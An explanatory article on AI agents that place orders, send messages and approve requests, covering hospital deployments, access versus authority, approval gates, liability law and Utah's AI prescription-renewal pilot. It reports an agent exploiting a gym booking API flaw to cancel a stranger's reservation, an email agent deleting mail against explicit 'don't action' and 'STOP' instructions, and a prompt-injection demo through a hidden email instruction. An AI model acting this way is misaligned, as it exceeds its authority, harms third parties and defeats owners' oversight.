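# Autonomous action by AI models in ordering, messaging and approval systems, and human approval of high-risk actions

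## What it means for an AI system to act in an ordering, messaging or approval system

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, that can act in other software as well as produce text. Hospitals, insurers, shops and public offices run much of their work through software that places orders, sends messages, and approves or refuses requests. Once someone connects an agent to that software, the text it generates can trigger a delivery, a letter or a refusal. Software makers, clinicians and researchers disagree about which of these actions a person should approve beforehand.

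An ordering system commits someone to supply something. When a physician orders a drug, the hospital pharmacy starts preparing it, and when a company issues a purchase order, it commits itself to paying a supplier. A messaging system sends people information they may act on, such as a note to a patient about a test result or a reply to a customer about a late parcel. Messages can cause harm even though they seem safer than orders, because a patient who reads that she should stop a medicine may stop it that evening. In an approval system, the software answers a request that someone else has made, such as a request for a refund or for prior authorization. Prior authorization is an insurer's decision, made before treatment, on whether it will pay.

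In practice, ordering, messaging and approval systems overlap. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, has worked with three insurers to bring prior authorization checks into the record, and four health systems now use them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). A clinician who starts an order in the record can trigger a query to an approval system without leaving the screen.

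### From the model to the pharmacy

Suppose a patient running out of blood-pressure tablets requests a renewal through her clinic's website, and an agent handles the request. The model generates a tool call, a structured request that names a function in other software and fills in its fields, because it cannot access the medical record directly. Here the function is "renew prescription", and the fields specify the patient, drug, dose, quantity (ninety tablets) and pharmacy.

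The software that runs the model, which engineers call the harness, passes the tool call to the clinic's record software through a protocol. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes protocols as machine-readable contracts that specify in advance how an agent discovers the available functions, how it invokes them and how permissions work. Without a protocol, the model would have to improvise the format of each request, and such requests break easily. One widely known protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

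The record software then verifies the account or key behind the request, confirms that the account may use the function, and runs any allergy or drug-interaction checks the clinic has switched on. If the renewal passes and has a valid signature, the software sends an electronic prescription to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks and dispenses it. The model receives a confirmation and messages the patient that her tablets are on their way.

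Three things can stop a prescription before it leaves the clinic. The first is that the model can generate a question for the staff instead of a tool call, perhaps because the last blood-pressure reading is fourteen months old. This works only if the model identifies the case as doubtful. Otherwise, the request goes through and looks like any other.

The harness can also hold the request. Its developers can require a person to approve every tool call of a certain kind, however the model judges the case. ChatGPT has a control of this sort for the outside apps that users connect to it. On its ChatGPT help page, OpenAI tells people using voice conversations to review any action that needs approval with on-screen controls. If the developers forget to include a kind of tool call in the rule, those calls run without approval.

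Finally, the receiving system can block or restrict the action. The clinic's record software may offer agents no renewal function, or may accept a renewal only as an unsigned order that waits in a physician's queue. These restrictions are hard limits because the receiving software enforces them, and the model can't override them with anything it generates.

What an AI agent can do depends heavily on the system receiving its requests, as Epic's plans show. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's own agents would be able to perform tasks in other companies' applications. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, as saying that the company will build incoming MCP connections, which link other companies' agents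 to Epic's software, at the same time as outgoing ones. She did not specify which clinical and administrative functions the incoming connections would expose. Until Epic does, nobody outside the company can tell whether another firm's agent will be able to renew a prescription or only look one up. "MCP is just an API," said Brendan Keeler of the consultancy HTD Health at the same event, meaning that MCP provides a new way to call existing functions but does not add new ones.

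Keeler also mentioned that software can get around the list by operating the screens, clicking and typing as an employee would. This method can sometimes reach more of a workflow than a direct connection can. An agent that does this under a nurse's login is restricted only by the limits that the record software sets for the nurse.

### Access, authority and autonomous action

Access is the technical ability to perform an action through an account, key or connection. Authority is the right to perform it on someone's behalf, granted by a person, a contract or the law. For human staff, access and authority usually coincide, because whoever gives an employee access also explains what it is for, and the employee knows much about the job that nobody wrote down.

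An agent can easily have access to a function without the authority to use it. Suppose a clinic wants an agent to rebook missed appointments, and a technician connects it through a physician's login because that login reaches every calendar. The login can also sign prescriptions. When a patient writes to rebook and mentions that she has run out of tablets, the agent renews them. It had no authority to do so, because the physician had lent her login only for calendars, and the law might not have let her lend it for prescribing. A purchasing agent can make the same mistake if its login at a supplier's website lets it order a thousand laptops when the manager had agreed to ten.

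An autonomous action is one that takes effect before any person has approved that particular action. A manager who approved the installation of an agent has not thereby approved each refund it later makes. An autonomous action may or may not be authorised. If a shop tells its agent in writing to refund anything under £20 on the spot, each such refund is autonomous and fully authorised. The tablet renewal in the clinic was also autonomous, but it was not authorised.

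Software makers tend to let their customers decide what authority to grant. Deans reports that Seth Howard, who heads research and development at Epic, told the audience that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information, and that Epic could not be "the gatekeepers of every application". Thousands of separate hospitals and clinics are then left to decide which actions an agent may take over that connection, which is harder than deciding who may connect.

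### The steps from reading to executing

An AI agent can read, draft, propose or execute, and product announcements often don't distinguish between these steps. An agent that reads retrieves information and may summarise it. An agent that drafts prepares an order, a reply or a decision for a person to correct and complete. An agent that proposes presents one finished action, which a person only has to accept or reject. An agent that executes carries out the action so that it takes effect.

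Epic's charting tool proposes orders during a visit and collects them in a "shopping cart", which the doctor reviews and signs at the end, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*. AI tools also make proposals in approval systems. At Providence, a chain of 51 hospitals, one Epic tool suggests content for prescription prior authorizations. Staff accepted 91.8% of its suggestions in the first week after an upgrade, according to a Providence executive cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Providence’s AI tools hit 84% draft acceptance rate after Epic upgrade*. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the tool is very accurate or busy staff are clicking "accept" without checking.

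AI agents in medicine already carry out some administrative tasks, but clinicians still seem to make most clinical decisions. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in the opinion article *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, treat the distinction between recommendation and execution as critical and write that in current applications, agents gather information and clinicians decide. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems scale AI agents* reports that call-centre agents at Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. In TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, describes a tool that reads chest X-ray reports, finds those that recommend a follow-up and can schedule the appointment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* gives a messaging example,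 in which an agent finds that a patient is behind on vaccinations and can send a notice through MyChart, Epic's patient portal.

Hospitals probably began with appointment scheduling and reminders because a patient can cancel a mistaken appointment and ignore a needless reminder. Executives interviewed by Becker's Hospital Review described similar limits. Northwestern Medicine has deployed agents where it can tolerate a reasonable rate of error, and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. Prescribing is still left to humans almost everywhere, though Utah has begun pilots in which AI systems renew some prescriptions.

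### Approval, review and escalation

A person can oversee an agent at different moments. A gate is a point at which an action waits until a person approves or refuses it. Review after the fact means checking individual actions, or a sample of them, once they have taken effect. Escalation means that the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it itself.

Approval gates, review after the fact and escalation take different amounts of human time and fail in different ways. A gate takes up a person's time for every action that reaches it, including the hundreds that are fine. Review after the fact takes less time, since a supervisor can check fifty of last week's refunds and leave the rest, but its value depends on reversibility, meaning how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action. It is more useful for a mistaken refund, which a shop can recover, than for a tablet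 that a patient has already swallowed. With escalation, people see only the cases that the system selects, so they never see a case that it wrongly treats as routine.

One deployment can use all of these together. Dinc and Ardic sketch a hypothetical agent that monitors patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust according to a regular clotting test. The agent compares each result with the target range and looks for an explanation, such as a missed dose or a new medicine. It escalates critical values to a clinician at once and borderline ones to a scheduled review. Every dose change requires human consent, which is a gate. The hospital also regularly reviews how quickly staff responded to alerts and how the patients fared. Dinc and Ardic acknowledge that badly set thresholds could either overwhelm staff with alerts or let a dangerous change go unnoticed.

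### What hospitals were running in 2026

Oracle Health, one of Epic's main competitors, has an agent that listens to the conversation between doctor and patient. On 2 February, Oracle (2026) announced that the agent could now draft orders in the United States for laboratory tests, imaging, follow-up appointments, and new or refilled prescriptions. According to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), if a doctor mentions a medicine, the agent infers the likely dose, the frequency and the patient's preferred pharmacy, and prepares an order for review. It draws on the patient's earlier orders and the doctor's habits.

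So the agent drafts, and physicians "review and approve", according to the company's announcement. Other Oracle wording is looser. In a release of 19 August, Oracle (2026) describes the same feature as automating order creation, and a reader could easily think this includes execution. Oracle's product page lists "automating prior authorization requests" among the benefits, but the detailed entry lower down describes even the drafting of those requests as planned, and Oracle makes no commitment in the footnote to deliver it. A buyer who read only the headline would think the product was two steps further along than it is.

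Advocate Health, a large American hospital group, built its agents on Agent Factory, Epic's platform for making agents without writing code. HIStalk's *Monday Morning Update 3/30/26* (2026) reports that in March its chief digital and AI officer, Andy Crowder, described four prototypes for checking complex pharmacy orders and preparing infusion charts, with production planned for July. They were running by the end of July, and Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) calls them "autonomous agents handling inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart prep".

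HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) gives a fuller and more modest description. The pharmacy agent reviews a patient's history, medicines and progress notes and writes a short summary to help a pharmacist verify the order. "Autonomous" may be a fair word for software that does this unprompted, but the pharmacist still verifies the order. Other Advocate agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and send patients preparatory messages through MyChart. These agents come closest to carrying out actions themselves, but neither Epic nor HLTH states whether staff approve each message before it goes out, which a hospital would need to know when deciding where to require human approval.

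ECU Health, a system of nine hospitals in North Carolina, runs two agents that Epic developed. One summarises records for nurses who handle transfers between hospitals, and the other does so for case managers who plan discharges. Neither places orders or makes decisions. Sources disagree about which agent produced a reported saving of about 20 hours of chart review a week. Epic credits the discharge summaries, whereas HLTH credits the transfer agent, as does Fierce Healthcare, which cites Epic. The transfer agent seems more likely. ECU also reports that the transfer agent has produced no hallucinations, or invented statements, since it went live, but does not say how anyone checked for them.

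So none of the Oracle or ECU agents takes an autonomous action that reaches a patient, and at Advocate only the scheduling and messaging agents might. This could change fairly soon. Fierce Healthcare reports that Agent Factory, which only early adopters have so far, will become widely available in 2027. TechTarget reports that Epic wants future versions of its billing agent to complete and submit appeals independently. Phil Lindemann, Epic's vice president of data and research, says that customers' agents will run within the platform's existing guardrails and controls. Adam Farren, who runs the rival firm Canvas Medical, approves of the platform but doubts that hospitals are ready for it. He told MedCity News (2026) that hospitals should first prove themselves with narrow agents, because more can go wrong in a broader workflow.

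People hold roughly four views on how much hospitals and businesses should let AI agents do. The first is that whoever grants an agent access has already given all the permission it needs. The second is that a person should approve every consequential action. The third is that approval should be reserved for high-risk actions and the rest sorted into risk tiers, each with a set level of human approval. The fourth is that limits built into the software are more trustworthy than anyone's approval. These views differ on four questions that evidence can at least partly answer: whether automation makes errors larger, whether human reviewers catch the errors, whether AI agents recognise when to stop and ask, and what evidence would justify reducing human review.

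## The view that granted access is enough

The case for letting an agent use whatever access it has starts from the owner's choice. An owner who connects an agent to a mailbox, a booking account or a credit card does so voluntarily and can usually disconnect it later. On this view, connecting the agent gives it permission to act, and an agent that asks again at every step is like an assistant who has the company card but still phones the manager before each taxi ride.

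Asking for approval at every step also uses up time the owner hoped to save. Suppose a shop receives 300 refund requests a day and a clerk needs two minutes to settle each one, for a total of ten hours. If an agent settles them and the clerk spends one minute approving each, the shop still pays for five hours of work. If the clerk reads closely enough to catch mistakes, approval may take as long as the original job.

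Delay also does harm, often to people who had no say in it. A patient whose tablets run out on Friday evening may wait until Monday for someone to approve a renewal that was correct all along. If one renewal in a hundred is wrong, requiring approval makes 99 patients wait so that a reviewer can look for the one error, which the reviewer may miss. Review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the waiting causes. That may well be true for a dangerous drug, but it's hard to see why anyone would require approval for a place in a gym class, since the class could fill up while the request sits on the owner's phone.

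Defenders can add that the owner pays for the agent's mistakes, such as a wrong purchase, and so has a good reason to set sensible limits beforehand. They can argue that an outsider who insists on approval gates is second-guessing a decision that is the owner's to make.

### Who holds the view

Few people explicitly defend this view. Andrew Bird comes closest in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, an essay on the website of Affinda, which sells AI software to businesses. Although his own agent had gone well beyond what he wanted, as described below, Bird argues that agents become valuable only with "fairly generous permissions" and that these are worth granting. He calls this a tradeoff in which the owner gets more power but also a larger "blast radius", meaning the damage that one mistake can do. He defends granting wide access, but doesn't claim that he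 had authorised everything his agent did with it.

Many more people build or use software as if access were enough. OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model operate a user's files, accounts and messaging apps. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the opening sentence of its website: "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar, checks you in for flights". To work as a full personal assistant, OpenClaw needs access to all of a user's data and systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*. Many users install it on a small Mac that they leave on day and night, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, so it does much of its work when nobody is watching. A user can tell OpenClaw to ask before acting, but that instruction doesn't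 reduce its access.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that Bird's experience was a "pretty fun" case that showed how powerful agents can be. He said it could happen with any harness and that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject such behaviour. His answer relies on the model's judgement, rather than limits on access, to keep the agent within bounds.

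The systems that receive these requests are often built on the same assumption. A shop's website checks a customer's identity at login and then treats every later request from that account as the customer's own. According to a commentary in SC Media, brokerages can make the same mistake by assuming that whoever sends a trading instruction is the person authorised to trade. The assumption was acceptable when customers used these systems themselves.

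### From access to authority

The weak point of this view is that an owner can freely give an agent access, knowing that mistakes are possible, without authorising what the agent then does.

Owners can pass on only the rights they have. A tenant may lend a friend the key to the building's post room, but she can't authorise the friend to take the neighbours' parcels. An owner can also withhold authority without removing access. If the tenant says "collect my letters and leave the parcels", the key still gives the friend access to both. Her instruction would be pointless if having the key were enough to entitle the friend to take the parcels.

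A defender might reply that an owner who could have narrowed the access, and didn't, accepted whatever followed. This is fair if the owner knew what the access included and could have chosen something narrower, but often neither is true. A login may include functions that its holder has never seen, and many services let outside software access either the whole account or none of it. For instance, the physician's login that the clinic lent its scheduling agent also let the agent prescribe.

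The argument from delay gives an owner a reason to authorise more actions in advance, but it doesn't show that the owner has done so. For example, a patient's need for tablets doesn't by itself give a scheduling agent the right to prescribe them.

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

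Hardy's compiler worked for both the operators, who supplied its permission, and the customer, who supplied the file name. It could not keep track of which permission was for which purpose. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions for a purpose that whoever granted them never intended. Hardy's remedy was to make the request carry its own permission. A customer who wanted output in a file would have to supply permission for that file, and no customer had permission for the billing file.

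An agent that reads email is very vulnerable to this problem, because the people who write to it can decide what its access is used for. ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, describes a demonstration by the researcher Matvey Kukuy. He emailed a running copy of OpenClaw with instructions hidden in the message, and the agent acted on them immediately. The owner had granted the agent access to deal with the owner's correspondence, but the agent used those permissions to do what Kukuy had written. Treating access as authority would mean that the owner had authorised instructions from any stranger who knew the address.

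### The gym booking

Bird's case involved no malicious outsider. He was tired of competing for popular classes at his gym, so he set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book them. The gym's booking software had an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs send it requests, and Bird writes that the agent found flaws in how the API checked permissions. The agent could reserve classes months before the gym meant to open them to anyone.

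Bird later asked the agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a class that week. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent as replying that the API made no authorisation checks when someone cancelled another person's reservation, and that "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The cancellation went through, and Bird moved up to third.

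Bird asked the agent to put the other member back. It replied that it had "no way to restore them" and that the person would have to rejoin the list. Its messages also contained an apology and a promise to leave other people's places alone. Bird then told it to draft an email explaining the flaw to the software's maker. In the draft, the agent compared the requests that lacked a permission check with others in the same API that had one. This difference may be why it could cancel a stranger's place but couldn't restore it.

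The evidence comes almost entirely from Bird. In his essay, Bird says only that the agent "could cancel" other members' reservations. It did so, according to the messages that ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported on 10 August 2026. ABC News identified him only as Andrew, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* links the two accounts and dates the event to 30 April. Neither Anthropic nor the maker of the booking software responded to requests for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. Information Age notes that many readers distrusted a story from someone who sells AI products. The story is still plausible, because the messages are specific and missing permission checks are a common fault in web software.

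If the account is accurate, nobody had authorised the cancellation. Bird asked whether he could move up, and the agent treated the question as an instruction to try. Even if he had ordered it to remove the first person on the list, the cancellation would still have been unauthorised, because the place wasn't his to cancel. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence agency, responded a day after the ABC report, noting that the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it (ASD, 2026). ASD advised individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and avoid giving them broad access, which is almost the opposite of what Bird concluded from the same events.

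### The inbox

Summer Yue directs research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was trying out OpenClaw on her email. She had used it for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well and she came to trust it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then started using it on her real inbox.

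Willison (2026), on his weblog, reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages. One command, with the comment "Nuclear option", moved everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. At 6.00 p.m. she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer where it was running.

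Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter summary, and the model continues from the summary. Yue's instruction to wait was in the part that the harness compressed, and she says it was lost. The agent still had the task of clearing the inbox and the access to do so.

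Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message that says only "stop". If they were right, the model received her longer messages as ordinary conversation, and sending "stop" alone would have ended the episode. She called the incident a rookie mistake.

Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an audience in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". But the commands in the screenshots excluded recent mail and the messages on the list. Yue may also have been able to recover the deleted mail, because Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days.

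Yue's case is nonetheless the clearer counterexample to the view. She had the right to delete her own mail and could have passed that right on to the agent. She had given it access to do so, but had stated in writing that it must wait for her. If access were enough, she would have authorised the deletions she had forbidden.

### What went wrong in each case

Different things failed in the two cases, and a remedy for one would not have helped with the other, though reports often group them as agents "going rogue".

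Yue's agent had wider access than its task required. She wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with permission only to read mail. With a read-only connection, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even though the instruction was lost. Bird's agent also had more access than its task required, but not by his choice. He supplied a login for booking his own classes, and the flaw in the gym's software extended that access to everyone else's.

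In the gym case, the website showed members a booking window, but the underlying software accepted requests outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*. SC Media gives a financial equivalent, an order limit that a trading app displays but the broker's server doesn't apply. The missing check on cancellations also made the booking software a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The gym had given it power over every reservation to serve the members who made them, and it used that power against one member at the request of another's agent. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI hadn't created the gym's vulnerability and had only found it faster than a person would. That is true, and it puts much of the blame on the software's maker, but the cancellation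 was still unauthorised.

The instruction that failed in the inbox case existed only as text in a conversation. In *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class*, TechRadar's AI editor explains that after the gym story he decided to add a sentence to all his prompts forbidding the agent to exploit vulnerabilities, change other people's bookings or do anything irreversible without asking him. Such a sentence might have saved the stranger's place at the gym, but Yue had written a similar one and compaction removed it. In a guide for OpenClaw users, VelvetShark recommends storing lasting rules in files that survive compaction instead of typing them into the chat. This would keep the rule from being lost, but the model could still fail to follow it.

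A check on the mail server would have helped Yue only if she had asked for one, because there was otherwise no reason to stop an owner from deleting her own messages. In the gym case, the stranger needed a check on the server, and the only setting on Bird's side that could have replaced it was one that held every request for his approval. The later section on built-in limits examines how much of this checking receiving systems can take over.

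### Who answers for an unapproved action

When an agent buys the wrong thing, its owner will probably have to pay. Kiplinger, an American personal finance publication, compares an agent to someone who has borrowed the owner's credit card. If the borrower makes a bad purchase, the bank treats it as authorised because the owner handed over the card. Its claim rests on one interview with Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity verification company Nametag, who has an interest in selling stronger checks. Kiplinger names American Express as the only card provider that currently protects customers against an agent's mistaken purchases.

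American payment rules give the comparison some support. Regulation E, the federal rule on debit cards and electronic transfers, limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers. But under its official commentary, a consumer who gives someone a card and permission to use it is fully liable even if that person exceeds the permission, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. Under federal credit card law, a use is authorised if the user had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe that someone may act for her, even if she never agreed. The drafters had human borrowers in mind, and courts have not yet settled how the rules apply to software.

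Contract law also supports this view. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or respond to transactions without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A shopper therefore can't get out of a purchase her agent made merely by showing that she never saw it.

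Section 10 of the act lets people cancel some mistaken transactions, though probably not this one. It covers an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website. She can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided that she reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. If her own agent enters 100, she arguably made no error herself. Many websites also show a confirmation page, which counts as a chance to correct the order, and an agent can click through it in a moment. Where this rule doesn't apply, section 10 provides that the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern.

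Companies are responsible for their agents' messages too. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small-claims case about this, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in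 damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but other tribunals could easily follow its straightforward reasoning.

Being liable for an action is different from having authorised it, so these rules don't show that access is enough, even though each makes the party that set up the agent bear the cost. Air Canada never authorised its chatbot to offer refunds after travel, and its written policy forbade them. The tribunal still held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, because it had carelessly given a customer false information on which he reasonably relied. The commentary on Regulation E is a clearer example, since under it the owner must pay even when the borrower has exceeded the owner's authority. Such rules protect banks, sellers and customers, who can't see what an owner privately told her agent.

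The outcome can differ under criminal law. IBTimes UK identifies three Australian offences that might fit the gym case, and each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird apparently learned of the cancellation only afterwards, so the stranger could lose a place through an unauthorised act for which no person is guilty. Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for a related evasion, in which a company excuses itself by blaming the algorithm. Firm liability rules make that excuse harder to use and give owners a reason to be careful, but they apply after the event, and money can't fully repair every kind of harm. Utah's pilots of automated prescription renewal also have to settle who is liable, but a patient who receives the wrong drug may suffer harm that a lawsuit can't undo.

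### What survives of the view

Granting an agent access can also authorise it to act when the grant specifies the action, its limits and the people it may affect. A shop that tells its agent to refund anything under £20 has specified most of this. The action is a refund, the limit is £20, and the people affected are the shop, which has agreed to pay, and a customer who asked for the money. Requiring another approval for each refund would add delay without giving the agent any authority it lacked.

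Bird could have given a grant of this kind by telling his agent to book any free place in a morning class inside the normal booking window and to leave other people's reservations alone. The agent could then have acted at midnight without waking him. Yue could have given permission to archive newsletters more than a month old but not to delete anything. A written grant can still get lost or be misread, so it is safer to limit the agent's access to what the grant allows. Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give a shopping agent a separate account with a limited balance, which caps the owner's losses even if the agent misreads its instructions.

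Owners most easily overlook the other people an agent affects, because they tend to think about what it may do for them. An owner can accept risks to her own mail and money, but not on behalf of the next person on a waiting list. ASD specifically says that a person should review and approve an agent's dealings with third-party services and other users. In a hospital or an insurance office, nearly every order, message and refusal affects somebody other than the account holder, so access alone justifies much less there than in a private inbox.

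## The view that a person should approve every consequential action

Supporters of this view would let an agent read, draft and propose, but would require a person to approve every consequential action before the agent takes it. An action is consequential if it could seriously affect someone's health, money or rights. Doctors' organisations have argued for the view most actively in 2026, mainly because Utah has let a start-up called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions.

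### Why a person should decide

A protocol covers the facts its writers expected to matter, but other facts often matter too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's Medical Licensing Board, warned that the 190 drugs Doctronic may renew include blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer. Smith says he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, says a refill request may be a doctor's chance to spot a worsening condition. If a patient asks for a new inhaler three weeks early, a doctor would want to know why she is using it so much, whereas a protocol can be used to approve or refuse the request without asking.

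This argument works only if the reviewer can find something the agent missed. A doctor who has treated the patient for years may well do so, but one who has never met her and reads only the agent's summary probably won't. Some physicians also think renewals need less judgement than the argument assumes. Lance Downing, who practises and teaches at Stanford, said he didn't consider them "necessarily a risky or even impressive task" for AI, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026).

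Supporters also want a named person to answer for each decision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. A doctor who signs a bad prescription may have to explain herself to the patient, a court and a licensing board, and could lose her licence. A software company can pay damages but has no medical licence to lose. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether such a company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

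A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. A doctor who has twenty seconds for each renewal is in that position. The consumer group Public Citizen therefore asks for oversight that is "substantive, not symbolic", and for a clinician who "meaningfully reviews patient-specific circumstances".

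The third argument would hold even if the software made fewer mistakes than people do. A woman might lose her housing benefit because she missed an interview while she was in hospital, and the form had no field for that. An official can listen to her, see that the rule didn't anticipate her case and make an exception. Supporters think a public office owes her that hearing. This is a strong reason to involve people in refusals but a weak one to involve them in approvals, since hardly anyone who receives a benefit complains that a computer granted it. A prompt appeal to a person might also meet that obligation, without requiring human approval beforehand.

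Mitchell and colleagues' *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes a more general case for human control. The paper ranks agents by how much control the developer gives the model, from programs where the model's output has no effect on what happens next to agents where the model writes and runs new code of its own. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people rises with each level, and they oppose building agents of the highest level at all. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. A person reviewing an agent's summary may lack such a separate source of information. An agent that can only choose from a clinic's fixed list of functions falls below the level that Mitchell and colleagues want to rule out, so their paper supports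 human control in general more than it supports human approval of every renewal.

### What the American Medical Association adopted

In June 2026 the American Medical Association's House of Delegates, which sets the association's policy, debated a committee's proposal that the association lobby for a ban on AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool. The delegates kept the proposal's title, "Prohibiting the Independent Practice of Medicine by Artificial Intelligence", but replaced the ban with conditions, according to the preliminary text in the association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). Under the conditions, autonomous and semi-autonomous tools must work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". They must also respect continuity of care, come with auditable data on safety and efficacy, and follow the relevant regulations, including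 those on liability.

"At the direction of" is looser than "with the approval of". A doctor could direct an agent to renew one patient's thyroid tablets for a year, and each renewal would take effect without her seeing it. The American Medical Association might not accept that reading. Its press release *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker".

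The Utah programme fits the condition badly in any case. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the doctor who first prescribed a drug may not know that Doctronic has renewed it. The company adds the renewal to a shared medication history but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

On insurance, the AMA asks for human review mainly of refusals. It wants a physician to review any adverse decision informed by AI, and that physician must be licensed in the patient's state, work in the relevant specialty and have no incentive to deny care. It also says an insurer shouldn't rely on an AI recommendation alone to cut off a medicine it has already approved, and that a physician should read the patient's record first. Henry writes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA will press insurers to disclose the clinical logic, sources and version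 history of any tool used in a refusal.

The AMA doesn't ask for the same review when an insurer's software approves a request. With prescriptions, it worries about approvals instead, because a wrongly approved drug can injure the patient. So a rule that a person must approve every consequential action has to be worked out for each system, according to whether its approvals or its denials cause the harm.

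### The Utah Board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by eleven of its fourteen members, asking the state to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. The heads of the state's professional licensing division and its AI office answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

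| Subject | The Board's letter | The state's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The Board learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Medical professionals should review every proposal first. | Several medical professionals reviewed it before launch and suggested many changes. The state will involve the Board more in future. |
| Clinical judgement | Each refill requires a fresh assessment of dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. | The AI must check side effects, interactions, allergies and continued effectiveness. It must escalate complex or conflicting cases. |
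| Outdated treatment | Patients may stay on the wrong therapy for months or years. | Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days, and a physician must see the patient at regular intervals. |
| Authorisation | Refills require a physician's authorisation for good reason. | A physician approves every renewal in the current phase. Later phases move review to after the prescription and then to random samples. |
| Money | Financial motives overrode the duty to protect patients. | The state has no interest in any company's financial outcome. |
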